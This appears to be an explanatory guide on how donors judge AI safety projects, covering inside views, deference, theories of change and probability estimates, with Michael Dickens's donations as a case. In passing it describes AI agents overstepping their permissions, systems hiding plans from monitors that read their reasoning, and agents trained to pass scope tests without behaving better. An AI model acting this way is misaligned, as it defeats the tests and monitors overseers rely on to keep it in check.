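# How donors form their own views of AI safety projects, and when to defer

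## What is an inside view, and how does it differ from deferring?

Donors fund much of AI safety, the field of research, policy work and training that aims to reduce the risk of serious harm from advanced artificial intelligence. Its projects are hard for them to judge because the work is technical, many projects are new, and few have evidence yet that they have reduced any risk. A donor has an inside view of a project when she judges it using her own model of how it works, one she can explain and test step by step. She defers when she adopts or acts on someone else's judgement because of who holds it, without having checked the reasons. Most donations mix the two.

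A donor has $50,000 and is choosing between two projects (this example is invented, as are the others below that have no source). One is a research group that builds monitors, which are programs that watch what an AI system does and raise an alarm when it misbehaves. The other places engineers as advisers in legislators' offices. The donor asks a researcher she knows, whom the whole field respects. He prefers the monitoring group, so she sends it the money. If a friend asks her why, the only reason she can give is that the researcher preferred it.

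Now suppose she spends a few weekends on the question instead. She writes down how the monitoring group's work would reduce harm. The monitor has to catch misbehaviour in today's systems and in more capable ones that may hide it better. Then an AI company has to install it, and somebody there has to act on its warnings. Charities call such a chain of steps a theory of change. In the advisers' theory of change, engineers take posts that people with less technical knowledge would otherwise have filled, a bill on AI comes up, their advice changes the text, and the new text changes what companies do. She looks for the weakest step in each chain and finds, for example, that the monitoring group has never spoken to anyone at a company that could install its work.

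She may write the same cheque either way. But if the large AI companies later announce that they will build their own monitors, she can see which step the news affects and whether the group still adds anything only if she traced the chain herself. Otherwise, she has to ask the researcher again. A crux is a claim that would change her decision if she changed her mind about it. A donor who has only deferred usually cannot say what her cruxes are, apart from the researcher's continued approval.

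### The sense from forecasting

Psychologists coined the phrase "inside view" with a different meaning, to describe a forecasting habit they regarded as a common source of error. In *Beware the 'inside view'*, Kahneman describes encountering it in the 1970s, after he assembled a team to write a high-school curriculum on judgment and decision making for the Israeli Ministry of Education. After a year of weekly meetings, the team had a detailed syllabus, a couple of chapters and a few trial lessons. He asked everyone to write down privately how long a finished draft would take. The answers ranged from one and a half to two and a half years, and most were around two.

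He then asked Seymour Fox, the team's expert on curricula, about other teams that had started from nothing. Fox said that about 40 per cent had never finished and that, as far as he could recall, the rest had taken seven to ten years. He rated their own team slightly below average. The team carried on anyway and finished the book after another eight years, but nobody used it.

Fox's own guess had been as optimistic as everyone else's. He knew the history of the other teams but had not connected it with the forecast until somebody asked him to. Kahneman calls the accuracy of the seven-to-ten-year forecast a fluke that should not count as evidence for the method.

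In this sense, an inside view is a forecast based on the details of the case at hand, and an outside view is a forecast based on how similar cases turned out. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky called these the "internal" and "external" approaches in *Intuitive Prediction* (1977), a report for the US Department of Defense that became a journal article in 1979. They separated singular information, such as the plot and author of a new novel, from distributional information, such as how novels generally sell, and found that people rely on the singular information even when they have little of it. *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (1993), by Kahneman and Dan Lovallo, used the modern terms and blamed over-optimistic forecasts on an inside view that anchors predictions on plans and scenarios.

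Kahneman and Tversky argue that attention to detail produces optimism because people misjudge how small risks combine. A plan holds only if nothing goes wrong, and each possible problem looks unlikely on its own. With twelve independent hazards, each with a 5 per cent chance of striking, the chance that at least one strikes is 1 − 0.95¹², or about 46 per cent. People seldom recognise how large the combined risk is, and the slack they add to a schedule rarely covers it. The external approach avoids this problem because it uses the delays of past projects, which already reflect such hazards, so nobody has to list them.

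The details of the case still count for something. Kahneman and Tversky proposed that a forecaster choose a class of similar cases, estimate how outcomes spread across it, make an intuitive guess about the present case, judge how well such guesses have predicted outcomes before, and then pull the guess towards the class average accordingly. The simplest formula that does this is

forecast = average + r × (guess − average),

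where r runs from 0, when guesses have been worthless, to 1, when they have been perfect. Say that research groups like the one with the monitors take 24 months on average to produce a working tool, that the donor's impression of this group suggests 6 months, and that she gives her impressions an r of one third. Her forecast is 24 + ⅓ × (6 − 24), or 18 months. Kahneman and Tversky cautioned that nobody had yet tested their procedure systematically.

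For AI safety projects, it is hard to choose the reference class. A new research group could be compared with university laboratories, software start-ups or campaigns. These classes have different averages, and the outside view can't settle which one to use. *Inside outside view*, an entry on LessWrong, a discussion site where much of this debate took place, describes the same deadlock over whether to compare the internet with agriculture or with television. Some questions have almost no comparable past cases. Kahneman and Tversky's example was the date of a cure for leukaemia. A donor can find past cases far more easily for whether a team will publish within two years than for whether its work will make a catastrophe less likely.

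### The sense in AI safety

In *How I Formed My Own Views About AI Safety* (2022), Neel Nanda, then a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, describes an inside view as, roughly, a clear model and argument that leads from basic, reasonable beliefs about the world to a conclusion without needing to defer to anyone. He concedes that the concept is fuzzy. He and others use "outside view" for the opposite, which is believing something mainly because smart people they respect believe it. Nanda notes that the forecasting literature uses the terms differently, so people who work on AI safety are not recommending the habit that Kahneman warned against when they urge each other to form inside views. He also notes that forecasters tend to trust the outside view more, while inside views have the better reputation in the circles he describes.

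Kahneman's sense of "inside view" is about the kind of evidence (the details of the case, or the record of similar cases), and Nanda's is about whose reasoning the belief depends on. A donor who looks up what became of the last forty graduates of a training programme, and expects the next class to do about as well, takes an outside view in Kahneman's sense and defers to nobody. Another donor believes a detailed account of how one research result will lead to safer AI systems because a famous scientist told it to him. He is deferring in Nanda's sense, even though his forecast is an inside view in Kahneman's sense because it comes from the details of the case.

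In *Taboo "Outside View"*, Kokotajlo (2021) lists from memory what he had heard people call an "outside view" or an "inside view" in hundreds of conversations. His "outside" list includes forecasting from a class of similar cases, extending a trend, correcting for a suspected bias, going along with expert surveys, and distrusting anything that sounds like science fiction. His "inside" list includes detailed causal models, models of any kind, subject expertise, and intuition. One well-known forecast of when AI will transform the world appears on both lists. So does deference, which people call an outside view when they defer to many people and an inside view when they defer to a few, so a donor who copies three trusted friends would count as having an inside view.

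Kokotajlo complains that the good record of one method lends undue credibility to the others called "the outside view". Studies of forecasting support the use of similar past cases, but he guesses that only about a fifth of the appeals to "the outside view" involve any. He wants people to drop the terms "inside view" and "outside view" and name the method they mean. One reviewer of the post objected that misuse is a poor reason to give up a useful concept, and that, as he remembered it, the slogan had tended to make conversations worse. Another reader kept using the terms because he thought the methods grouped under each had something real in common, with outside views relying on patterns and inside views on mechanisms. Kokotajlo replied that what mattered was how the advice worked in practice, and that a poll would help.

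The milder advice seems enough for a donor, as long as deference has a separate name. From here on, an "inside view" is a judgement based on one's own model, an "outside view" is a judgement based on how similar cases turned out, and "deference" is reliance on other people's opinions, whether many or few.

### Which view to report and which to act on

A donor who has an inside view but knows that better-informed people disagree with it has to keep track of two beliefs, her independent impression and her all-things-considered view. *Independent impression*, an entry on the effective altruism movement's online EA Forum, defines the first as a belief formed without deferring to the beliefs of others. The second allows for that deference. According to the entry, Gregory Lewis made the same distinction between a credence "by my lights" and a credence "all things considered".

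An independent impression may draw on other people's arguments. If a grantmaker (someone who decides on grants, usually with other people's money) points out that the monitoring group's lead engineer is about to leave, the donor should revise her impression, because she now has a reason she can weigh herself. But the mere fact that the grantmaker is doubtful belongs in her all-things-considered view, not in her independent impression.

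The usual advice is to give one's independent impression when others ask, label it as such, and act on one's all-things-considered view. For example, a donor might think a project has a 60 per cent chance of working, based on her own reasoning, while three grantmakers who looked at it each say 20. If she gives all four opinions equal weight, her all-things-considered view is 30. A second donor, whose own impression is 50 per cent and who has also heard from the three grantmakers, then asks what she thinks. If she says 60, he averages five separate opinions and gets 34. If she says 30, he gets 28, because he has counted the grantmakers' doubts twice, once directly and once through her. If this repeats down a line of donors, it produces an information cascade, in which people copy earlier choices and their own evidence no longer shows. Nanda gives the danger of cascades as a main reason for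 keeping the two beliefs separate. He tries hard to form his own views, but defers a good deal when he makes big decisions because he expects the combined view to be closer to the truth.

A person can learn that most experts disagree with her, conclude that they are probably right, and still find that her original reasoning seems sound because she cannot yet see what is wrong with it. The philosophy paper *Six Roles for Inclination* treats this as an ordinary state of mind and calls her still "inclined" towards her first view. She may go on voicing that view even though she has decided not to act on it, and the paper argues that such inclinations can make a group of inquirers more accurate.

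There is also a case for acting on the independent impression. If every donor did so, the spread of grants would roughly match the spread of honest opinion in the field, whereas if they all acted on much the same weighed-up view, the money could concentrate on whatever scenario most people think most likely. In a related example from Nanda, an onlooker faced with ten good researchers who all believe different things should give each a 10 per cent chance of being right, but will get more research done by fully adopting one researcher's outlook. This applies only partly to donors, because a researcher has one working life and needs a single outlook to guide hundreds of small decisions, while a donor can divide a budget ten ways. The concern about money concentrating is more serious, but it is about what donors do as a group, and it gives a single donor no reason to think her own impression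 more accurate than it is.

### Why inside views come in degrees

Everyone who forms a view of an AI safety project defers to other people on some parts of it. A forecast of when AI will match human abilities draws on economics, chip manufacturing, finance, international politics and machine learning, and probably no one is an expert in all of them. Even someone who understands such a forecast well enough to rebuild it will have taken the chip prices from someone else.

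Nanda therefore describes a spectrum. People start by deferring, and they progress by forming a more detailed picture of where they defer and why. His own first thought was roughly that intelligence is powerful and that smart people were worried. Later he could say that training might produce a system with a different goal from the one its trainers intended, and that such a system would have reason to seek power. He points out that even in this much fuller account he takes a lot on trust, including that AI this powerful will arrive, that current methods will lead to it, and that trained systems can develop their own goals in this way. After more than a year of full-time research, he said he was still very confused. He compares forming an inside view to doing a doctorate, which takes several years and covers one narrow area.

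It is therefore useful to ask how many times a donor can answer "why?" before her answer becomes "because he says so". Breaking a claim into smaller claims is also a way to build a view. Our donor with the monitors might manage three steps and then stop at the claim that the method will still work on more capable systems. A specialist might manage seven. Neither can answer every "why?" without deferring, but three steps may be enough for the donor if her decision depends on the second.

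The depth of an inside view also varies by subject. Someone who spent ten years on a legislator's staff can tell whether the people running a placement programme understand how offices hire, which committees matter and how much an adviser can change, but she may have no idea whether a monitor works. She can reasonably hold an inside view on policy placements and defer on monitors, and she doesn't need a view on the whole of AI safety before giving to either. Experts' knowledge is limited in the same way. Nanda would defer to a Cambridge professor on mathematics, but not on how best to teach it to undergraduates, since the professor has probably not tried enough methods to know whether others work better.

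### Three cases on the border

The first donor can recite an expert's argument that a monitor reading an AI system's written reasoning will catch a harmful plan before the system carries it out. A friend asks what happens if the system does not write its plan down, and the donor has no answer. If he sees that the objection challenges the first step of the argument, and becomes less sure of the conclusion until someone answers it, he has an inside view, though an incomplete one. If he stays just as confident because he assumes the expert must have thought of that, his belief depended on the expert's standing all along, and he is deferring. Anyone can memorise an argument, so reciting one fluently is weak evidence of an inside view. A better sign is whether the donor's confidence changes when a step looks weaker.

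The second donor has known a project's founder for fifteen years. He has watched her run two organisations and close one of them when it stopped working, and he gives because he trusts her judgement. By the definition, he defers, because he adopts her judgement on the grounds that it is hers. But he has his own evidence that she hires well and admits mistakes early, and he could defend his opinion of her against a sceptic. He therefore has an inside view of one step in the theory of change, whether this team will carry out its plan, and defers on whether the plan would reduce risk if carried out. His justified confidence in the team may make him too confident in the plan. He can check for this with Nanda's question about experts: how much feedback do they get from the world, and would they know if they were wrong? A founder finds out within a year or two whether her staff leave and her money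 lasts, but she may never find out whether her research made a catastrophe less likely.

The third donor picks a fund by its stated thesis. The *AI safety funder bulletin* lists such theses side by side. One funder offers fast grants to new projects and individuals, and another gives between $5,000 and $200,000 to individuals, independent researchers and new projects. Suppose the donor has worked out for herself that the field loses able newcomers because nobody will pay for their first six months, and she chooses a fund for that reason. She has an inside view about strategy, but she defers on every individual grant, because a thesis leaves most choices open and two grantmakers who share it could fund entirely different people. If the thesis merely appealed to her, and she could not say what evidence would count against it, she has no inside view even of the strategy. She is trusting the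 fund, and should ask what she knows about the people who run it.

### Who pays for AI safety work at the end of 2026

The biggest funder is Coefficient Giving, known as Open Philanthropy until November 2025. It began by giving away the fortune of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, and now also advises other donors. According to its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and was on track for more than $1 billion in 2026. Its share of the field's total funding is uncertain.

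Much of the new money may come from Anthropic, which listed on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. NPR's *AI giant Anthropic raises more than $100 billion in record-setting IPO* (2026) gives a price of $83 a share and a valuation of around $1.5 trillion. The seven founders have pledged to give away 80 per cent of their equity, a pledge worth $112 billion at that price, according to the Associated Press story *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, published by KSL. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* (2026) valued the same pledge at $37.8 billion in March, when investors valued the company at $380 billion.

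The staff have made pledges too. UA.News' *Anthropic’s IPO could direct up to $156 billion to charity* cites TechCrunch's estimate of about $23 billion from employees and $53 billion in matching gifts from the company. The company has also put 5 per cent of its shares, worth about $80 billion, into its own fund, whose first announced commitment is $200 million to study AI's effects on workers. All this money is for charity in general, and nobody knows how much will reach AI safety, though TechCrunch's interviews suggest the field will be among the main recipients. Many employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027.

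## How does a donor build a view of a single project?

A team of engineers asks a donor for $500,000 to build tests of whether AI agents stay within their authorised scope. An AI agent is a system that carries out tasks by itself, such as editing files or sending emails, and its authorised scope is what its user has permitted it to do. The team and all its figures in this section are invented, but a donor can ask the same questions about any project. She should answer them in writing and revisit an earlier answer whenever a later one casts doubt on it.

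### The risk, and the steps that reduce it

The donor begins by stating the risk that the project addresses, narrowly enough that the project could fail to address it. "Advanced AI may be dangerous" would fit any application. A better version is "A company releases an agent without noticing that it oversteps its permissions, and the agent does serious damage." She can then see that the project's tests would do nothing about a company that knows its agent oversteps and releases it anyway.

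Then she writes out the theory of change. The team builds tests that catch overstepping. An AI company runs them on an agent before release. The results persuade the company to delay, restrict or repair the agent, so the agent does less damage.

A project can have more than one such chain. In *Where I Am Donating in 2024* (2024), Michael Dickens, a donor who publishes the reasoning behind his gifts, found two for METR, an organisation that tests large AI models for dangerous capabilities. In the first and more obvious chain, METR finds something alarming and the company stops. Dickens doubted this would happen, because companies often refused METR access and would probably interpret an ambiguous result in whatever way let them carry on. He had more hope for the second, in which policy-makers use METR's methods as a template for regulation. If the agent-testing team also hopes to interest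 regulators, the donor should write out that chain separately, because she can't learn from AI companies whether a regulator wants the tests.

### Understanding the plan before judging it

Nanda advises people to understand a position before they evaluate it, because doing both at once is very hard. People who try both accept something that sounds obvious without noticing the gaps, or dismiss a strange idea before they have seen its merits. He says you understand a position when you can explain it to the people who hold it and they agree that this is what they think. Until then, he suggests taking their assumptions as given. If a step looks dubious, you add "this step works" to their assumptions and carry on. He also recommends summarising whatever you read, which he guesses takes twice as long and is worth ten times as much.

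Our donor's first reaction to the proposal is that AI companies surely test their own agents. She asks the team why those tests are not enough, and the engineers reply that companies test agents on familiar software, whereas agents mostly overstep in software they haven't used before. She doesn't know whether that is true, but the case for the project depends on it, and she would not have discovered this by arguing only against the project as she first understood it.

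Once the donor can state the plan to the team's satisfaction, she looks for arguments against it. Nanda suggests taking one claim, setting a timer for five minutes, and writing down as many counter-arguments as possible, good or bad, then discarding the bad ones. He recommends doing this even for claims that look sound.

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who commented on this advice, doubted that understanding a view can be separated so neatly from evaluating it. He found it hard to imagine someone who could predict how an expert would respond to new evidence but could not evaluate the expert's view. He thought the sensible part of the advice was that you should not reject an expert's view until you have tried hard to make it work, and donors need to follow only that part.

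### Zooming in

The steps in the chain are still too big to judge. Nanda's method for splitting them is "zooming in". You start with a claim that you cannot assess, which he compares to a black box, and replace it with several smaller black boxes. His example is the claim that it is valuable to work on reducing existential risk from AI, meaning the risk that AI causes human extinction or something about as bad. He splits it into four:

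- AI that matches human abilities will probably arrive within 50 years.
- By default, it will likely want things that lead to catastrophe.
- If it does, it will likely succeed.
- People can do something today to make this less likely.

Each claim is uncertain and assumes the ones before it. Someone who doubts the third knows which claim to read about. If part of the argument stays confusing, Nanda says to label it as confusing instead of pretending to understand it.

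The donor splits the step in which a company adopts the tests into four conditions. Someone with a say over releases has to know that the tests exist. The tests have to run on the company's systems without weeks of extra work. The company has to be willing to use an outsider's tests on an unreleased agent, and the results have to arrive before the launch date is fixed. She can probably check the first two conditions with a few emails.

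Shah agreed that such a tree is a good way to measure how deep an inside view goes. He was less sure that drawing one is a good way to build a view, because the hard part is finding the right breakdown. He wrote that early on, even the first and second levels will be bad and will change over time. He and another experienced researcher have different ways of breaking down the question of why to work on AI safety. He thought zooming in was more useful for extending a view that is already fairly well developed.

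This is a serious problem for a beginner, because a bad breakdown usually leaves out a step, and she can't find a missing step by studying the ones she has. Our donor's chain has such a gap. A company could train its agent on the tests until it passes them, and the agent might behave no better anywhere else. She won't discover this by estimating the chance of adoption more carefully, but she might if she supposes that every step on her list came true and the damage still happened, and then asks how.

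A beginner can also start from someone else's breakdown, ideally using one from the team and one from somebody who turned the team down. She then defers on which questions matter but can still answer them herself, and she can ask about any differences between the two breakdowns. She should expect to discard her first breakdown, so it makes little sense to spend a week refining its numbers.

### Putting a number on each step

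With a tree she is willing to use, the donor gives each step a probability, assuming each time that the earlier steps have happened. She puts the chance that the team builds working tests at 0.7. If it does, the chance that a company adopts them is 0.3. If a company adopts them, the chance that the results change a release decision is 0.2. Finally, she puts the chance that the tests would not have existed without the donation at 0.5. The product is

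0.7 × 0.3 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.021,

so $500,000 buys about a 2 per cent chance of changing a decision. Dividing the cost by the chance gives about $24 million per changed decision.

If she doubles the adoption estimate to 0.6, the product doubles to 0.042 and the cost falls to about $12 million. Doubling any other factor would have the same effect, so the arithmetic alone gives her no reason to focus on adoption. Which estimate deserves her attention depends on how far each could reasonably move and whether she can find out. The table shows the cost per changed decision when one estimate moves to either end of the range she finds plausible and the others stay fixed.

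| Step | Best guess | Plausible range | Cost at low end | Cost at high end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The team builds working tests | 0.7 | 0.5 to 0.9 | $33 million | $19 million |
| A company adopts them | 0.3 | 0.1 to 0.6 | $71 million | $12 million |
| The results change a release decision | 0.2 | 0.1 to 0.3 | $48 million | $16 million |
| The tests would not exist otherwise | 0.5 | 0.3 to 0.8 | $40 million | $15 million |

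She should investigate adoption first, because it has the widest range and she can narrow it. If she asks the safety staff at three companies and all of them would run the tests, she moves her estimate towards 0.6. If all three already have something better, she moves it to 0.1 or below. An outsider will find it much harder to learn what executives would do with bad test results a week before a launch.

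### What the product leaves out

The biggest omission is how much a changed decision is worth. A company changes a release decision when it postpones a launch for two days to fix a small fault, and also when it cancels a dangerous agent. The donor can't tell whether $24 million is cheap until she knows which kind of change to expect.

Funders in other fields can sometimes fill this gap. *Giving Tuesday* (Zvi Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces a fundraising letter about the Jones Act, an American law that restricts which ships may carry goods between US ports. The letter quotes Dylan Matthews of Coefficient Giving, who estimates that a 1 per cent chance of repealing the Act ten years early would justify spending $1.7 million, which implies $170 million for a guaranteed repeal. He could give this figure because economists can estimate the value of the shipping the Act blocks, and because his colleagues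 in global health and wellbeing require a fixed return of 1,000 to 1, in their own units, on each dollar they spend. Nobody has a comparable figure for keeping a badly behaved agent off the market. The donor can still ask what kind of changed decision would be worth $24 million to her, and whether these tests are likely to produce one.

Multiplying the four estimates also treats success as a single event. Several companies might use the tests for years and change many decisions as a result. Or no company might use them, but other researchers might reuse the code and the engineers might go on to better projects. All four estimates could also be too high for the same reason, for example if they all come from one optimistic conversation with the team, so a donor should be suspicious of an unusually good result.

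### Marking deference and finding the cruxes

The donor writes the source of each number beside it. The 0.7 is largely her own judgement, because she has tried the team's earlier software. The 0.3 for adoption came from the team's leader, the 0.2 came from a grantmaker she trusts, and the 0.5 is her guess. She already wanted to check adoption, but it becomes a higher priority once she sees that her only evidence for it comes from someone who wants the money.

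A donor need not drop a project because their view of it rests partly on deference. The researcher Richard Ngo wrote in *My 2025 donations so far* (2025) that his $50,000 grant to the Alignment of Complex Systems research group owed much to his respect for Jan Kulveit's philosophical and technical thinking. Because Ngo disclosed this, anyone who wants to change his mind about the grant knows to offer evidence about Kulveit's judgement.

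To find her cruxes, the donor needs to decide when she would say no. Suppose she would pay up to $45 million per changed decision. Changing her estimate for building the tests alone, or for whether they would exist otherwise alone, would not change her answer at any value within her range. Her answer would change if adoption fell below about 0.16, or if the chance of changing a decision fell to the very bottom of its range. Those two estimates are her cruxes, and she can do something about one of them.

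### What would happen without the donation

Counterfactual impact is the difference a donation makes compared with what would have happened without it. The donor's estimate of 0.5 depends on whether another funder would have paid this team and whether another team would have built much the same tests. If she thinks there is a 0.7 chance that no other funder would have paid and a 0.7 chance that no other team would have built similar tests, and the two are independent, she multiplies them to get 0.49.

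A donor can look into whether someone else would fund the project by finding out who funds such work and when they decide. The *AI safety funder bulletin* reports, for instance, that the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which Jaan Tallinn finances, closed its 2026 rounds between April and July and planned to announce recommendations between September and November. If the team had applied there, a donor approached in August could wait for the recommendations. If another funder would have paid, her gift still frees that funder's money for the next project on its list. Dickens was relaxed about replacing the Survival and Flourishing Fund's money because he generally likes its grants.

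Sometimes nobody can answer the question in time. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which campaigns for a halt to the most advanced AI development, missed the $6 million target of its fundraiser at the end of 2025. According to MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026), a donor then offered $2.9 million in January to complete the goal, and Dustin Moskovitz gave $10 million shortly afterwards. Someone deciding in December could have seen the shortfall but couldn't have known that these gifts were coming. The $2.9 million was meant to fill whatever gap remained, so an extra $10,000 from another donor in December might only have reduced that gift by $10,000. But the roughly 350 people who gave to the fundraiser may have helped persuade the large donors.

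She also needs to know what further money would buy, which past results may not show. PauseAI US organises protests and lobbies for a pause in AI development. Its appeal in *Thoughts on my relationship to EA* projects a budget of $440,000 with no major upgrades, and sets a fundraising goal of $1 million for 2026, to build a reserve and hire beyond its three staff. The group's record is good evidence of what a gift within the first $440,000 would do, because that money continues its current work, but much weaker evidence about a reserve or a fourth employee. The donor should ask the agent-testing team what it would do with the first $250,000 and what it would add with the second. If the first half pays for testing the one kind of agent that most companies sell, she may want to fund only that.

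### Ways the project could do harm

The tests could reassure people wrongly. If an agent passes and the company announces the result, customers may give the agent access to systems they would otherwise have kept closed. The donor should estimate this harm the same way she estimated the benefit. If she thinks there is a 0.01 chance that the donation leads to a bad release through false reassurance, and that release would do about as much damage as a changed decision prevents, the harm cancels nearly half of the 0.021 she estimated for the benefit. She should add any other harm she can think of, such as published tests teaching people how to make an agent overstep.

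Teams rarely bring up how their work could give false reassurance, and a donor can learn something by asking. Engineers who have thought about the problem will have some plan for it, perhaps a rule about what a company may claim after passing a test.

### What would count as failure in a year

Before she gives, the donor writes down what would convince her in a year that the project is failing, because once she has given, almost any result can look like progress.

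*Using forecasts to inform donation decisions* gives a question template that suits most AI safety projects: by the end of 2028, will a named outside actor take a costly action, documented in public records, in which it risks something by relying on the project's new work? This measures uptake rather than impact, but people who disagree about impact can still agree on whether uptake happened. For the agent tests, the actor could be any of the large AI companies, and the action could be publishing a statement, before releasing an agent, that it ran the tests on that agent.

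She might set two milestones for the project to reach within a year: a working version of the tests and one company using them. By her own estimates, the second has only a 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 chance of ever happening, so if no company has adopted the tests, she has learned little about her judgement. If the tests do not exist, she has learned more, because she thought they would probably be built. Either result may be reason enough not to give again.

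### Research, advocacy and training

The same procedure applies to other kinds of project, but different steps are uncertain. For technical research, the donor mainly wants to know whether the result is right, whether it will still hold for more capable systems, and who will use it. It is especially hard to judge what would happen without the donation, because AI companies do a lot of safety research themselves and several large funders look for neglected ideas. In *AI safety landscape and strategic gaps*, a September 2025 report for the research organisation Rethink Priorities, Dickens gave this as one reason for leaving technical research to others.

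To assess policy advocacy, a donor needs to know who makes the decision, what they believe now, and whether the policy change would matter. Dickens would like to see how passing a regulation would help humanity survive. He doesn't require one law to prevent extinction by itself, but many proposals have no causal link to survival at all. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* recommends judging AI governance work by whether it changes people's minds, not by how clever its papers are, though its author declares a personal stake. Changes of mind are harder to count than papers, because a legislator who signs an open letter may have held the same opinion for years. The donor should therefore ask what the legislator said before meeting the advocates. Much of the evidence will also come from the advocates themselves, which is why Dickens finds lobbying harder to assess than protests.

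Advocacy can also backfire in ways that research mostly can't. In *The Flood*, Leicht warns that political money for AI safety can rouse opponents and invite suspicion if it flows too narrowly and visibly. Leicht also reports that conspicuous spending by the industry has already put some candidates off talking about AI at all. A donor to a campaign should ask who else is funding it and how a hostile newspaper would present the list of donors.

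A training programme is hard to judge because a donor has to work out what the graduates would have done otherwise. An impressive list of their jobs is weak evidence, because a selective programme picks people who were likely to get good jobs anyway. Applicants who just missed a place would make a better comparison, and a donor can ask whether the programme tracks their careers. She should also ask what the graduates do in their jobs, as Dickens did in 2024 for the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which places fellows in government and think tanks. He looked at six pieces of fellows' work that the institute had highlighted and judged three perhaps marginally useful, one irrelevant and two likely harmful. He concluded, with 55 per cent confidence, that the world would be better off without the institute. That is only slightly better than even odds, and six published pieces are weak evidence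 about people who do most of their work inside offices, but he was right to examine what the fellows did. He also pointed out that OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic all had founders who worried about the risk from AI, so teaching people to worry about the risk does not show that they will reduce it.

### A real case: Michael Dickens in 2024 and 2025

Dickens worked from the top down, choosing a cause and then an approach before he looked at organisations. In 2024 he argued that existential risks deserved his money more than his earlier causes, mainly animal welfare and global priorities research, and that AI was the largest of those risks. He then favoured policy work over technical research, with 80 per cent confidence, because he did not expect researchers to work out how to make advanced AI safe before it arrived. Within policy, he leaned towards advocacy over further research, and towards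 people who wanted to slow AI development and were willing to oppose the AI companies.

He gave confidence levels for many of these claims. He was 80 per cent confident in favouring policy over technical research, 85 per cent in slowing AI down, and 80 per cent in working against the companies. If these were independent, the chance that all three are right would be about 54 per cent. They are probably not independent, and a gift can do good even if one of them is wrong, but a ranking of organisations that depends on all three is less certain than any one of them.

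Dickens also built a rough model comparing research with policy. His median guesses were that making AI safe through research would cost about $100 billion and that the world would spend about $1 billion. Both guesses were very uncertain, so a donation to research still had some chance of determining whether it succeeded. In the model, policy was about three times as cost-effective as research. The ratio rose above 1,000 with somewhat more pessimistic inputs, and fell below 1 if research had close to an even chance of succeeding without government help. Dickens said he had chosen policy before building the model and would have changed the model if its result had contradicted that choice, though he would have changed his mind if he could not find a reasonable way to make the model fit. The model is therefore poor evidence for his choice, but it shows that the choice depends mainly on how close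 research is to succeeding without government help.

In *Where I Am Donating in 2024*, a donor reviewed 28 organisations, spending an hour or two on each and stopping as soon as he found a reason not to give. He broadly wanted a group that persuades policy-makers, concentrates on existential risk, works on American policy and is short of money. His top choice was the AI Safety and Governance Fund, which tests which messages about AI risk persuade people, followed by PauseAI US, the Center for AI Policy, Palisade Research and MIRI. He planned to give $30,000 to PauseAI US and $5,000 each to its sister group PauseAI Global and the AI Safety and Governance Fund. Readers disputed several of his steps, and one commenter, apparently from an organisation he had reviewed, said PauseAI US was likely to do more harm than good.

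Dickens wrote that he was not qualified to evaluate policy organisations and would have liked to defer to an expert grantmaker, but most of those he found concentrated on technical research. Founders Pledge, which advises donors, did recommend policy groups, but three of its seven picks were the three he liked least among those he reviewed. His own view still relies partly on other people. He said that he had no expertise in AI and did not really understand technical alignment research, the work on making AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend, yet he counted it in MIRI's favour that he had usually agreed with its criticisms of that research. His pessimism about research is a large part of why he gives to policy, though it is among the views whose reasons he was least able to check. He also avoided groups that Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) had funded, because he distrusted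 its judgement on AI policy, so its choices partly determined his, much as they would have if he had deferred to it.

*Where I Am Donating in 2025* (2025) keeps his priorities in mostly the same order, with better support for some of them. In 2024 he had backed protests on what he called vague arguments. The following April he reviewed the strongest studies of protest and became fairly confident that peaceful demonstrations help. Those studies covered nationwide protests, and he found no good evidence on small ones like PauseAI's, so he is still guessing that the findings apply to them, which is the step that matters most for his donation. In the September report he similarly reasons that if protests don't backfire, milder advocacy probably won't either, and admits that he has no direct evidence. He also records an unresolved disagreement well there, noting that some people he respects think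 advocacy backfires by default, and that he may be missing something because he doesn't understand why they think so.

Some of his reasons were new. He had come to think that PauseAI US's letter-writing campaigns to Congress might be its most important work. In 2024 he had mentioned them only briefly and had not considered that they might matter so much. He gave MIRI a bonus because he had liked it for ten years and expected to keep liking it. He became less optimistic about the AI Safety and Governance Fund because he was unsure about its new project and how far message testing could grow. He was also warier of people in AI safety generally, and believed that a large minority of them were predictably making things worse. He planned to give $40,000 to PauseAI US, a little over a month of its projected 2026 spending. He also published the questions he still had to answer about political groups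 that can't take tax-deductible gifts, such as how a friendly candidate for Congress could turn out badly.

The protests had produced no big visible effects during the year. Dickens counted this as only weak evidence against them, because he had expected it. He thinks most of the value of protests comes from the small chance that they grow very large, perhaps after an alarming event. He may be right, but a donor who believes this could give for a decade without seeing evidence that would change her mind. She would need an earlier sign to watch for, such as whether attendance is rising.

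The largest unexplained judgement in his tree is near the top. He thinks a pause in AI development is a bad plan but less bad than the others, and he admits he has no strong argument for this: "It just seems true to me." A reader who disagrees can reject his ranking and still use much of his research on the organisations, because he wrote the steps down separately. Having separate steps may also help him. In November 2026 he published a new donation post in his newsletter, Philosophical Multicore, and opened it by saying he did not want to spend 200 hours on the decision again.

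## How well can anyone predict which projects will do good?

The donor considering the agent tests can now explain why she gives them a 2 per cent chance of changing a company's decision, but she doesn't yet know how accurate such estimates tend to be. The largest studies come from medical research and machine learning, where experts judge thousands of proposals and papers a year. These experts can usually tell weak work from good work, but they often disagree about which of the good work is best, and their scores don't predict well how it turns out.

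### Do evaluators agree?

If two experts read the same application and one predicts the project will succeed while the other predicts it will fail, one of them is wrong. So disagreement limits how accurate evaluators can be on average.

Pier, Brauer and colleagues (2018) recreated the review process of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds medical research, in *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications*. They found no agreement about quality in the scores or written critiques that 43 reviewers gave to 25 applications. An application's result seemed to depend more on who read it than on what it proposed. According to the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Reviewers of NIH grants cannot distinguish the good from the great*, each reviewer was consistent in how they turned a number of weaknesses into a score, but reviewers differed from one another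 in how they did this.

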